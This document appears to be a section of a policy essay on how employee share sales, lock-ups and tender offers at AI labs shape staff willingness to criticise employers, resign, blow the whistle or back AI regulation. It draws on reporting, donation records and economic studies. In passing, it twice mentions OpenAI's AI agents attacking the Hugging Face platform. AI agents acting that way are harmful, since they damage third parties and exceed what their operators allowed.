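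The main reversal appears to have lasted. The evidence is better for 2024 than for the two later sales, whose reported terms don't include separate figures for former staff. None of the coverage mentions a critic whom OpenAI shut out, and such a person would have had good reason to complain publicly. But these sales took place while investors were eager to buy. Current staff's priority would matter much more if demand fell, and by December 2026 OpenAI was having trouble completing its latest funding round.

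### Anthropic's rules after its listing

Anthropic set out its lock-up terms in its prospectus, so staff and investors could read them before trading began. The table takes the founders' terms from Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* and the staff terms from Mint, which drew on Business Insider's reporting.

| When | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff, except founders | 10% of their shares |
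| After the first results as a listed company, early 2027 | Staff, except founders | Another 35% |
| Afterwards | Most staff | The rest, through pre-arranged trading plans |
| After the first-quarter results, or by mid-May 2027 | Founders | Up to 29% of the shares under their lock-up |
| After the third-quarter results, or a year after the prospectus | Founders | The rest |

More shares come out of lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Reports differ on who can sell on those dates. Gulf News said the December release was for small investors, while Financial Express included staff among the holders in this early period. Mint mentioned only the two chances in the table for staff to sell before they need trading plans.

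These are large amounts for many people. The Anthropic employee from the earlier example, who sold $2 million of shares in the 2025 buyback, had 1.43 million shares left. She could have sold $11.8 million worth on the first day at the listing price. If the price was still $83 at the next opportunity, she could sell another $41 million. Her savings would then be so large that further delays in selling could hardly influence whether she spoke out.

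The founders can sell much less for now. Their lock-up restricts the people who decide what the company releases more than it restricts everyone else, as Bebchuk and Fried recommended. But it lasts one year rather than the ten they suggested. It also didn't stop Dario Amodei from selling 3.4 million shares for about $280 million in the offering itself, according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

After the initial opportunities to sell shares, most staff will need a trading plan under US securities rule 10b5-1. An employee must state in writing how many shares she will sell, at what price and when. She can set up a plan only during a five-day period around the company's quarterly results. US rules then require a wait of at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many staff.

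An employee who signs a plan on 5 May 2027, for example, can sell from 4 July. If she decides just after the five-day signing window closes, she must wait almost three months for the next one and then another two before she can sell. Someone who suddenly wants to resign in protest may therefore have to live on her savings. But once the plan is in place, the sale should go ahead on the agreed date even if she has criticised the company in the meantime.

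Listed companies more commonly let ordinary employees sell during set periods after reporting results, and reserve preset trading plans for executives and some finance and legal staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. Anthropic considered requiring these plans for all employees to avoid suspicions of insider trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* reported that it also considered an unusually long lock-up for some holders to limit swings in the share price.

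Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees, gave Business Insider another reason. If staff can't trade on what they learn, executives can discuss sensitive matters with them more openly. That could be good for safety culture, because a company that feared insider trading might tell very few people about a worrying test result, and staff can't object to problems they don't know about. Greenip also said that Anthropic encourages staff not to pay too much attention to the daily share price, according to IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划*.

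### What a listing leaves in the company's hands

Once its shares trade on a stock market, a company loses most of the powers OpenAI had over employees' share sales in 2024. After the lock-up ends, Anthropic doesn't choose the buyers, set the price or cap each person's sales, and it can't limit selling to people who signed an exit agreement. An employee who leaves for a competitor and criticises Anthropic gets the same price for her shares as a loyal colleague. The lock-up also gives Anthropic little leverage over individuals, because the company fixed most of the terms in advance and applied them to broad groups.

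After a listing, the company still has power over when staff may sell their shares. *Shares eligible for future sale*, standard prospectus wording published by the law firm Cooley, makes those sales subject to the lock-up, securities law and the company's own insider trading policy. The company can change that policy and usually decides which staff may trade at a given time.

These limits most restrict the employees who have the most to report. Suppose an evaluator learns of a dangerous fault that would lower the share price if the public knew. The law forbids her to sell on that information, and she can't properly set up a new trading plan while she has it. She may therefore need money to resign when she can't lawfully sell shares to raise it. A plan she set up before learning of the fault avoids this problem, so selling regularly in advance is more useful to safety staff than being able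 to sell in an emergency.

A listing also leaves the company in control of unvested shares and new grants, which an employee normally loses if Anthropic dismisses her.

### Terms that separate selling from the lab's favour

A lab could stay private and still give up much of its hold over sellers. The simplest change is to give former staff equal access to share sales, and OpenAI has already done most of this. With the same cap as current staff, the employee in the first table could leave and still get $27.1 million of value from her shares, provided she took part in all the same sales. The rule also matters to current staff because, as Larry Albukerk, whose firm arranges sales of private-company shares, told CNBC, "employees are going to become ex-employees". OpenAI's later sales also weaken its original case for treating former staff differently, since it managed to include them, apparently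 even those at competitors.

Requiring the lab to hold sales on fixed dates would also give staff less reason to worry that a public dispute will scare off buyers. In 2024 OpenAI promised only to try to hold a tender offer about once a year, if the company and the market were doing well enough. When a sale is uncertain, an employee who criticizes the lab may fear that she is risking her colleagues' money as well as her own.

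In a bad year, the company might find no investors to buy the shares and have to spend its own cash just when it needed it. A lab could limit this risk by fixing the date and the eligibility rules while leaving the price and the total amount open. Staff would still be exposed to a fall in demand, but management couldn't quietly postpone a sale until an argument had died down.

The hardest power to remove is the discretion to exclude individuals from a sale. A lab can replace it with rules that anyone can check, such as requiring employees to have owned their shares for two years, but it will want exceptions for people who steal secrets or commit fraud. Somebody must then decide whether an employee has leaked a secret or raised a legitimate concern.

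In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Two of them had worked on its investigation of an attack by its AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. One, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the outside research group it had asked to examine the incident. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons. The three wrote that dismissals like theirs made current staff afraid to speak.

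Whoever is right about those dismissals, a lab that could also bar dismissed employees from tender offers would be ruling on a dispute it was part of. It could instead let an independent arbitrator decide, and let the employees keep selling until the arbitrator had ruled. That would protect people with genuine concerns, but it would occasionally mean paying someone who had betrayed the company.

Finally, a lab could promise in its equity contracts that people won't lose their shares or their access to sales for criticising it. OpenAI's 2024 statements promised much of this, but later managers would find a contract harder to withdraw. The promise would do little unless the contract also limited the lab's discretion, because a lab that can exclude people for vague breaches of policy can exclude critics without mentioning their criticism.

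## Whether staff with money in hand speak out or resign more readily

Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both left AI labs over safety concerns and have said enough about their finances to test whether money in hand makes people more willing to speak out or resign.

### Two resignations

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can). He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. He put that equity at 85% or more of his family's net worth. He wasn't yet sure what he would say, and he admitted that media attention scared him a bit.

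Kokotajlo also told worried readers that his family was doing fine. On the logarithmic measure used earlier for the cost of dissent, losing 85% of one's wealth scores ln(100/15) = 1.90. The employee in the worked example scored 3.93 before she sold $2 million of shares and 1.90 afterwards, so by that measure speaking out was about as hard for Kokotajlo as for someone who had already sold. His case fits the idea that a modest cushion is enough, but he might have refused to sign with a smaller one. He hasn't said publicly whether he had sold shares in any of OpenAI's earlier tender offers.

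He probably kept the equity, since OpenAI promised a month later not to cancel anyone's vested units, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. One reader of his account supported rewarding people who make such sacrifices, because the next person might be less willing. An earlier share sale could also make employees somewhat more willing, without needing a donor.

Coxon told Axios that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his equity would have vested. His announcement on X had more than 115 million views. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would cut corners in overseeing its models.

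A tender offer could have turned some of Kokotajlo's vested equity into cash that an exit agreement could not put at risk. It would not have helped Coxon, who lost his unvested Anthropic equity by resigning two months before he would have received his first shares. He could have waited for those shares and then said the same things.

Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made resigning affordable. Axios didn't report how much he had or whether he had sold any. OpenAI held a buyback open to former staff in August 2026, only weeks before he resigned. If he sold shares then, he spoke out with the proceeds in the bank, and if he didn't, he did so while holding a stake that could lose value if people took his warning seriously.

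### Leavers whose finances are private

Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, have resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". It did not name them. The presumption is reasonable, but nobody has reported how much stock these people had sold, how much they had saved or whether the money affected their decision.

Former OpenAI staff continued to criticise the company in 2025. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Kokotajlo were among the signers of an open letter opposing its plan to restructure. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge for permission to submit a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

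They acted about four months after OpenAI's December 2024 share sale, so some of them may have had millions of dollars in cash, but their transactions are private. Cash from that sale can't explain why Hilton and Kokotajlo first spoke out, because both had publicly criticised AI companies six months before it.

### The *Right to Warn* letter

Thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. They asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns, to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They also asked labs not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit", which seems to cover excluding someone from a tender offer.

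| Signatories | Gave their names | Stayed anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI's former staff had no job, unvested equity or future grant left to lose, but they still needed the company's permission to sell their vested shares. The contrast between current and former staff therefore suggests that people stayed anonymous more because of their jobs and unvested equity than because of unsold vested shares. A tender offer leaves the job and the unvested equity in place, although savings make it easier to do without a salary. Two former employees still hid their names, perhaps because they were worried about future share sales or a new employer.

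Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, worked at a company whose parent is publicly traded. That fits the argument that people speak more freely when they can sell their shares, but he is one person, and most of the other signatories came from OpenAI.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter came with few specific allegations. In the accompanying *New York Times* article, Kokotajlo made only one, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Kokotajlo had said after resigning that he was still bound to confidentiality by a document he signed when he joined OpenAI. Savings don't end such a duty, but they can pay for a lawyer to explain what it covers.

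William Saunders, another signatory, had resigned from OpenAI that February and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. By June he was willing to sign the letter by name. In between, OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. If Saunders had made such a promise, the release explains his decision to sign better than any likely change in his finances.

### The people who don't make the news

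Suppose ten of a lab's 1,000 employees publicly resign over safety, and eight of them had sold shares. Whether this is good evidence that selling frees people to speak depends on how many employees had sold in total. If 800 had sold, 1% of sellers and 1% of the others resigned, so sellers were no more likely to resign. If only 400 had sold, 2% of sellers and 0.33% of the others resigned, so sellers were six times as likely to resign. Newspapers report the resignations but rarely how many of the remaining employees had sold.

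Even the second result wouldn't prove that cash made anyone bolder, because an employee who already plans to resign has a good reason to sell first. The people who speak out may also have unusually strong convictions. Kokotajlo and Coxon were both willing to give up a lot of money, so we can infer little from them about a colleague who shares their worries but would speak out only if she stood to lose less money.

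Colleagues who shared Kokotajlo's concerns but said nothing may be fairly common. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Some of them probably just found better jobs. Others may have left for Kokotajlo's reasons without saying so, and some who shared his concerns may have stayed and kept quiet. To find out whether money affects who speaks out or resigns, one would need to know what the silent people owned.

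### Stock options and silence about fraud

Economists have more data on accounting fraud, because shareholders sue when they learn of it. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misreport their finances use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. An employee with options gains only if the share price rises above a set level, so she stands to lose money if she reveals that the profits are false.

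Together, Fortune (2017) and Posner (2016) reported that the sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies. While misreporting, these companies gave ordinary staff options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that weren't misreporting. Fortune put the gap at only 14%, perhaps after adjusting for other differences between the companies, and reported that grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped.

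Among the misreporting companies, option grants to ordinary staff averaged 2.44% of the shares where no employee blew the whistle and 1.37%, or 44% less, where one did.

If exposure to the share price keeps people quiet, reducing it should help them speak. The engineer in the opening example cut her exposure by about 40% when she sold $10 million of shares, which is close to the difference between these two groups of companies. This similarity might suggest that a large tender offer could noticeably increase the number of whistleblowers, but it doesn't establish that.

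But the study compares companies, and companies that grant more options may differ in other ways. A fast-growing company, for instance, might grant more options and also have happier staff who are less inclined to report misconduct. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, described the evidence as "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and called for research that would rule out other explanations.

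The options were also new grants, so if the study's explanation is right, much of the silence may have come from unvested equity. In that case an employee who sold her older shares would have nearly as much reason to stay quiet as before.

Owning shares could also make staff more willing to speak out. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control, so executives paid in stock should be more willing to report one. But the right to sell may not be enough, because the same paper cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) which found that unrestricted stock, which its owner may sell, also reduces whistleblowing. That result concerns people who hold saleable shares, though, and a tender offer matters most to those who sell.

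Rajgopal emphasized fear and company culture. He said in Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) that no one had spoken up in the Wells Fargo scandal, which involved 5,300 employees, because they were afraid of losing their jobs. Savings would ease that fear even for an employee who owned no shares in the bank.

### When money brings people forward

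Whistleblowers can also be paid. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (journal version 2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, more than auditors or the US securities regulator did.

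Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attributed the difference to money. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of what it recovers, and healthcare companies do a great deal of business with the government. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how heavily the government regulates each industry and how many layers of management its companies have.

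The healthcare findings are good evidence that money can change whether people report wrongdoing, but the reward there goes only to those who speak. An employee who sells shares in a tender offer keeps the cash whether she reports a dangerous model or says nothing. The sale leaves her with less to lose by speaking but doesn't reward her for it, so its effect should be weaker than the effect in healthcare. Lab employees may also worry about a risk that breaks no law, in which case there would be no fine to share.

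Of the employee whistleblowers whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many also had to move to another industry. A lawyer for James Bingham, who blew the whistle at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Someone facing that prospect needs enough savings to replace the income from the rest of their career, and the $1.2 million from the worked example might not be enough for a well-paid engineer in her thirties.

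Shareholders also lost money when a fraud was exposed, as share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the news. An employee with $10 million of shares would lose $2 million, or $1.2 million if she had sold 40% of them beforehand. After selling, she would still risk a large sum as well as her job.

The study's results on financial analysts, who research companies for investors, bear most directly on the claim that secure people speak more freely. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud were already top-ranked, compared with about 10% of the other analysts covering the same companies. Dyck and colleagues thought successful analysts worried less about how companies might respond. But the sample was small, and top analysts may also be better at spotting fraud or more likely to be believed.

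Legal protection seems to have helped less than one might expect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection for employees who report fraud in 2002, yet the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% to 13%. This counts a little against the earlier argument that savings should help for the same reason as legal protection. But auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% in the same period, so employees could have exposed just as many frauds as before. Dyck and colleagues also noted that protecting an employee's current job doesn't protect her from ostracism or get her promoted. Savings have the same limits, although they do let her leave the job.

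The more recent *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* looked at motives. Its two researchers randomly selected 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 26 whistleblowers appeared to have moral motives, while 8 had financial ones. Only four had used official channels that could have paid them, so financial motives might have been more common if more of them could have earned a reward.

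Thirteen of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation and fourteen had to overcome social pressure, such as working somewhere that strongly discouraged reporting. Only two had hesitated because of how their report might affect the organisation. If lab staff resemble these whistleblowers, savings would help with retaliation but do little about colleagues' disapproval, and a smaller stake in the lab's success would matter least.

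These whistleblowers may not closely resemble lab staff. About 43% of the cases involved government bodies, whose employees own no shares in them. The researchers also acknowledged that their sample includes only successful and famous whistleblowers. It therefore excludes anyone who kept quiet to protect their shares.

### What lottery winners do

A tender offer gives people a large sum of money at once, as a lottery win can. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players through tax and employment records. They compared players whose winnings differed only by chance. In one monthly draw, for example, 1,509 people each won one prize of random size. Any differences in how much the players later worked must therefore come from the money or from coincidence, and coincidence is unlikely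 to explain much in a sample this large. This evidence is stronger than any of the evidence on whistleblowers.

A prize of one million Swedish kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5%. The effect appeared almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Most of it came from winners working 1.3 fewer hours per week. The chance that a winner had a job or a business fell by only 2 percentage points. Cesarini and colleagues found no evidence that winners were more likely to change their employer, workplace or occupation.

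That prize was worth about five years of the average player's earnings. The employee in the worked example kept $1.2 million after tax. If her salary is about $280,000, in line with the earlier estimate of lab pay, the sale gave her a little over four years' cash pay. If lab employees responded as the Swedish winners did, a sale of that size would lead about two in a hundred to stop working and would hardly change how many moved to another job.

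Most of the Swedish winners presumably had no moral objection to their employer, so they had less reason to leave than a lab employee who thinks her company is reckless. The results are therefore much better evidence about resignation in general than about resignation over safety. They are no evidence about whether the winners became more outspoken at work, because tax records don't show that.

A share sale may also have less effect than a lottery prize, because a prize makes the winner richer while a sale turns shares an employee already owns into cash. If she was confident of selling them after a listing, she may have felt rich for years. An employee who resigns may also have to give up unvested equity, which few Swedish lottery players would have had to do.

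The largest sales, however, pay much more than most winners' prizes. The engineer who sold $10 million of shares would keep $6 million after tax, or more than twenty years' salary. She could retire on that, so the behaviour of someone who won $140,000 is not a reliable guide to hers.

A lab could run a similar comparison on its own staff. OpenAI's October 2025 sale let employees sell up to $30 million of shares they had held for at least two years. Someone who had held shares for 25 months could sell, while a colleague at 23 months could not, though the two would otherwise be much alike and have similar amounts of unvested equity. OpenAI could check whether people just above the two-year line later raised more concerns or resigned more often than those just below it.

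The December 2024 sale would be less suitable for this comparison because its two-year cutoff fell close to ChatGPT's launch, and people who joined before the launch may have differed from those who joined after. Resignations over safety are also so rare that there might be none on either side of the cutoff in a single sale. Concerns raised inside the company should be more common, but only the lab can count them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

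## Whether owning shares makes staff oppose regulation

If owning shares changes what staff say about politics, it should make them reluctant to back laws that would slow their own lab, and selling some shares should make them less reluctant. Lab staff have signed two large public letters on regulation and given millions of dollars to political groups. These letters and donations provide some evidence of how shareholders behave.

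### The letter for SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety measures and protected employees who spoke up about risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported it in a public statement that September. They wrote that it was feasible for labs to test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm.

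OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cited a count of 37 signatories from companies that opposed it: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Anthropic's staff risked less because Dario Amodei had already given the amended bill qualified approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

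The 15 OpenAI employees who signed the letter had probably sold little of their equity, since the company's large tender offers were still to come. So owning shares doesn't stop everyone from backing a law their employer dislikes. But OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees by the end of that year, so fewer than 1% of them signed. The rest may have disliked the bill, feared their managers or never seen the letter, and we can't tell from the signatures how many didn't sign because of their shares.

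### *Pacing the Frontier*

Far more people signed the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 didn't. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Fortune (2026).

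The table combines the launch list with figures from Andrew Trask, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask counted signatures that evening and divided the total by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories at launch | Signatories that evening | Share of staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 3.3% |
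| Google | 191 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not counted |

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may be much smaller than it looks. LinkedIn lists 10,473 people at OpenAI, but the company's average stock pay of $1.5 million was based on about 4,000 employees. If OpenAI's headcount is closer to 4,000, nearly 9% of its staff signed.

Google's low figure is harder to reconcile with the idea that financial exposure makes people oppose regulation. Google's staff own shares in a huge listed company that earns most of its money from products other than AI, and they can sell when they like. Anthropic's staff signed at about five times Google's rate, even though they had most of their wealth in one AI lab and couldn't freely sell their shares.

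Selection probably explains part of this. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and it tries to screen for them. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) relays a report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. Candidates have a reason to give a nobler answer, but the question suggests that Anthropic's leaders think equity could divide staff from the company's mission.

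The employers' attitude matters too, because OpenAI staff who signed the letter were agreeing with their company, whereas their colleagues in 2024 had publicly contradicted it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

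The rise from 15 signatories to 350 is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI's $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025 made staff more willing to sign, because the company had also changed its position and grown, and its agents had just attacked Hugging Face. Official approval didn't make everyone comfortable, since nearly a quarter of all signatories still withheld their names. Six of the 13 people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter had also withheld theirs.

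### What a signature costs a shareholder

The letter's signatories asked for very little that would immediately hurt a lab's share price. Thezvi, who admired the letter, pointed out that they were asking for preparations, not a slowdown now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, thought the letter was "still softpedaling". He objected that wording such as "emerging risks" let people sign without saying whether they meant today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity.

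Some signatories went much further in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A ban would presumably wipe out most of OpenAI's value. His comment is better evidence than his signature that someone at a lab can publicly consider a policy that would be ruinous for its shareholders.

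Even a selfish shareholder has almost no financial reason to refuse to sign a statement supporting regulation. Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares and expects a law to reduce their value by 10%, or $1 million. If her signature raises the chance of the law by one in 100,000, the expected cost of signing is $10. Any real pressure not to sign must come from elsewhere, such as managers, colleagues or her own wish to believe that the company she partly owns is doing good. Selling shares could weaken only the last of these, and perhaps not by much.

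Employees who own shares may also have a financial reason to prefer some kinds of regulation to voluntary restraint. A lab that slows down alone can lose customers to rivals, but it may keep most of its business if a law slows every lab. Suppose slowing down alone would halve a lab's value and a law would reduce it by 10%. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $5 million from her own lab's restraint but only $1 million from the law. *Pacing the Frontier* fits this pattern, since its signatories accept that no company can realistically slow down by itself. A law that was expensive for newcomers to follow could raise the value of established labs. An employee's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that she is acting against her financial interest, unless the law would clearly hurt her lab.

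### Who gives money to which side

Unlike signatures, political donations cost money, and US law requires campaigns to disclose most of them. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed lab staff's direct donations to campaigns up to the end of March 2026. Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 in 302 donations, an average of more than $12,500 per donor. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 in 162 donations, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

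The two main recipients of the Anthropic donors' money were Alex Bores, the primary author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who followed SB 1047 with SB 53. The RAISE Act and SB 53 are both laws that promote transparency about AI development. An individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 for a primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and many Anthropic donors gave the maximum.

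Much larger sums go to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described two rival networks. Leading the Future gets money from technology executives and investors who want rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Public First supports AI safety and gets much of its money from Anthropic's executives and employees.

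The table shows what staff gave to the two super PACs and the two candidates. The figures come from Transformer's tracker of official filings, except for the $250,000 gift, which Mission Local reported. The OpenAI figures are older than the others.

| Recipient | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff | Google staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | None | $12.5 million | None |
| Public First | $3.15 million | None | $250,000 |
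| Alex Bores | $263,000 | $50,000 | $73,800 |
| Scott Wiener | $202,199 | $53,050 | $80,151 |

OpenAI's total is misleading, because its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, gave the entire $12.5 million. Transformer found that his colleagues had given a total of about $103,000 to Bores and Wiener. So nearly every OpenAI employee in these figures donated to the side their president was spending heavily against. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reported that OpenAI distanced itself from his gifts, saying that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

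Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. He and Brockman are both founders whose fortunes depend on AI, yet they funded opposite sides, so a large stake in a lab evidently doesn't determine a person's politics. Amodei could easily afford the gift, though, since it was less than 0.01 per cent of his wealth, which Fore put at $15.5 billion.

Most lab employees don't appear in these records. The early Anthropic donations came from roughly 70 people at a company with thousands of staff. Six people gave about $4.3 million of the $5.29 million that Transformer later counted from Anthropic employees. Transformer suggested that the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where their money will do the most good, partly explains the pattern. Transformer isn't wholly detached, since its main donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose employees also gave to Bores or Wiener. But the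 filings are public, and anyone can check its totals.

Anthropic's donors also mostly agreed with their employer. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had doubled its own support for Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the super PACs, to $40 million. The company barred the use of this money in elections. The OpenAI and Google donors are fewer, but they are better evidence of whether shareholders will support regulation without encouragement from company leaders.

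Alex Turner, one of the Google donors, asked in 2023 under the name TurnTrout how to keep Google shares from clouding his judgement. He gave at least half of the about $19,000 that DeepMind staff donated to Wiener. He told Mission Local that he gave partly because no US law requires labs to notify the federal government of cybersecurity incidents. In July 2026 he publicly resigned over Google's AI contract with the Pentagon. Whatever he did about his shares, they didn't stop him from supporting regulation or leaving.

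### Cash for campaigns

Share sales may affect politics more by giving staff money to donate than by changing their minds. A campaign can't accept a promise of private shares in a lab, so an employee who wants to support a candidate needs after-tax cash.

Her salary is enough for a $7,000 donation, but probably not for the gifts that a few Anthropic employees made to super PACs. One engineer gave Public First $999,900, and another employee gave it $500,000. Fore reported that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, so the larger gift was worth roughly two and a half to three years of such pay before tax. Money from shares is the most likely source, though neither donor has said so publicly.

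The timing also fits, since Anthropic's staff sold $4.66 billion of shares in April 2026 and Public First's super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, most of it seemingly from Anthropic employees. But donors also had a good reason to give then because Bores faced a primary election in June. He lost to Micah Lasher after Think Big, which Leading the Future funds, spent millions against him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

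If share sales do provide political money, they provide it to both sides, since someone who wants lighter regulation can just as easily give the proceeds to Leading the Future. Among ordinary lab employees who have donated, far more have supported regulation than opposed it, so for now the extra money probably helps supporters of regulation. That could reverse if different people come to own the shares or if the owners' views change.

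### Experiments with shares and votes

People choose where to work and how much stock to keep, so comparing employees who own different amounts can't show how owning stock affects them. Economists have avoided this problem by giving shares to people at random.

Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, recruited 1,345 Israeli voters before the 2015 election and randomly gave some of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and incentives to trade for up to seven weeks. The experiment included no political messages. Those who received assets became about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

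The Israeli voters had almost nothing to gain financially from changing their votes, since their portfolios were small and one vote rarely decides an election. Jha and Shayo concluded that trading had made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions. By analogy, an AI lab employee with shares might pay more attention to anything that threatens the company, whether a strict law or an accident that regulation might prevent. We can't tell from the experiment which she would notice more.

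A similar experiment in England gave a clearer political result. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) gave a national sample money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions about equality, personal responsibility and economic policy, seemingly because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. If such views carry over to AI, owning shares might make employees somewhat more sceptical of regulation. But lab staff already know their industry, so they may learn much less from owning shares in it than a novice investor would.

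Both experiments measured what happened when people acquired shares. In a tender offer employees sell shares, which may not simply reverse the effect of acquiring them. People who have learned to trust markets don't lose that trust when they sell. A lab employee who sells a fifth of her shares also still owns the rest, so she has even less reason to change her mind. The experiments therefore give some support to the claim that owning equity shapes political views, but little to the claim that selling part of it reverses the effect.

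Selling shares should reduce staff opposition to regulation more if staff are simply protecting their money. *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2019) tested for this motive using US Congress votes on the 2008 bailout of the financial system. Politicians with more money in financial firms were more likely to support the bailout. But politicians who own bank shares may also think better of banks, so their investments might not have caused their votes. Each member of Congress also has a real chance of affecting the result, so the closest equivalent at a lab is an executive who lobbies the government, not an engineer who signs a letter.

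Small average effects could matter a great deal for public letters. A shift of 5 percentage points, in the middle of Jha and Shayo's range, would be larger than the 3.3% of OpenAI's LinkedIn headcount who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. So although hundreds of shareholders signed, owning shares could have kept hundreds of others from signing.

### Giving the shares away

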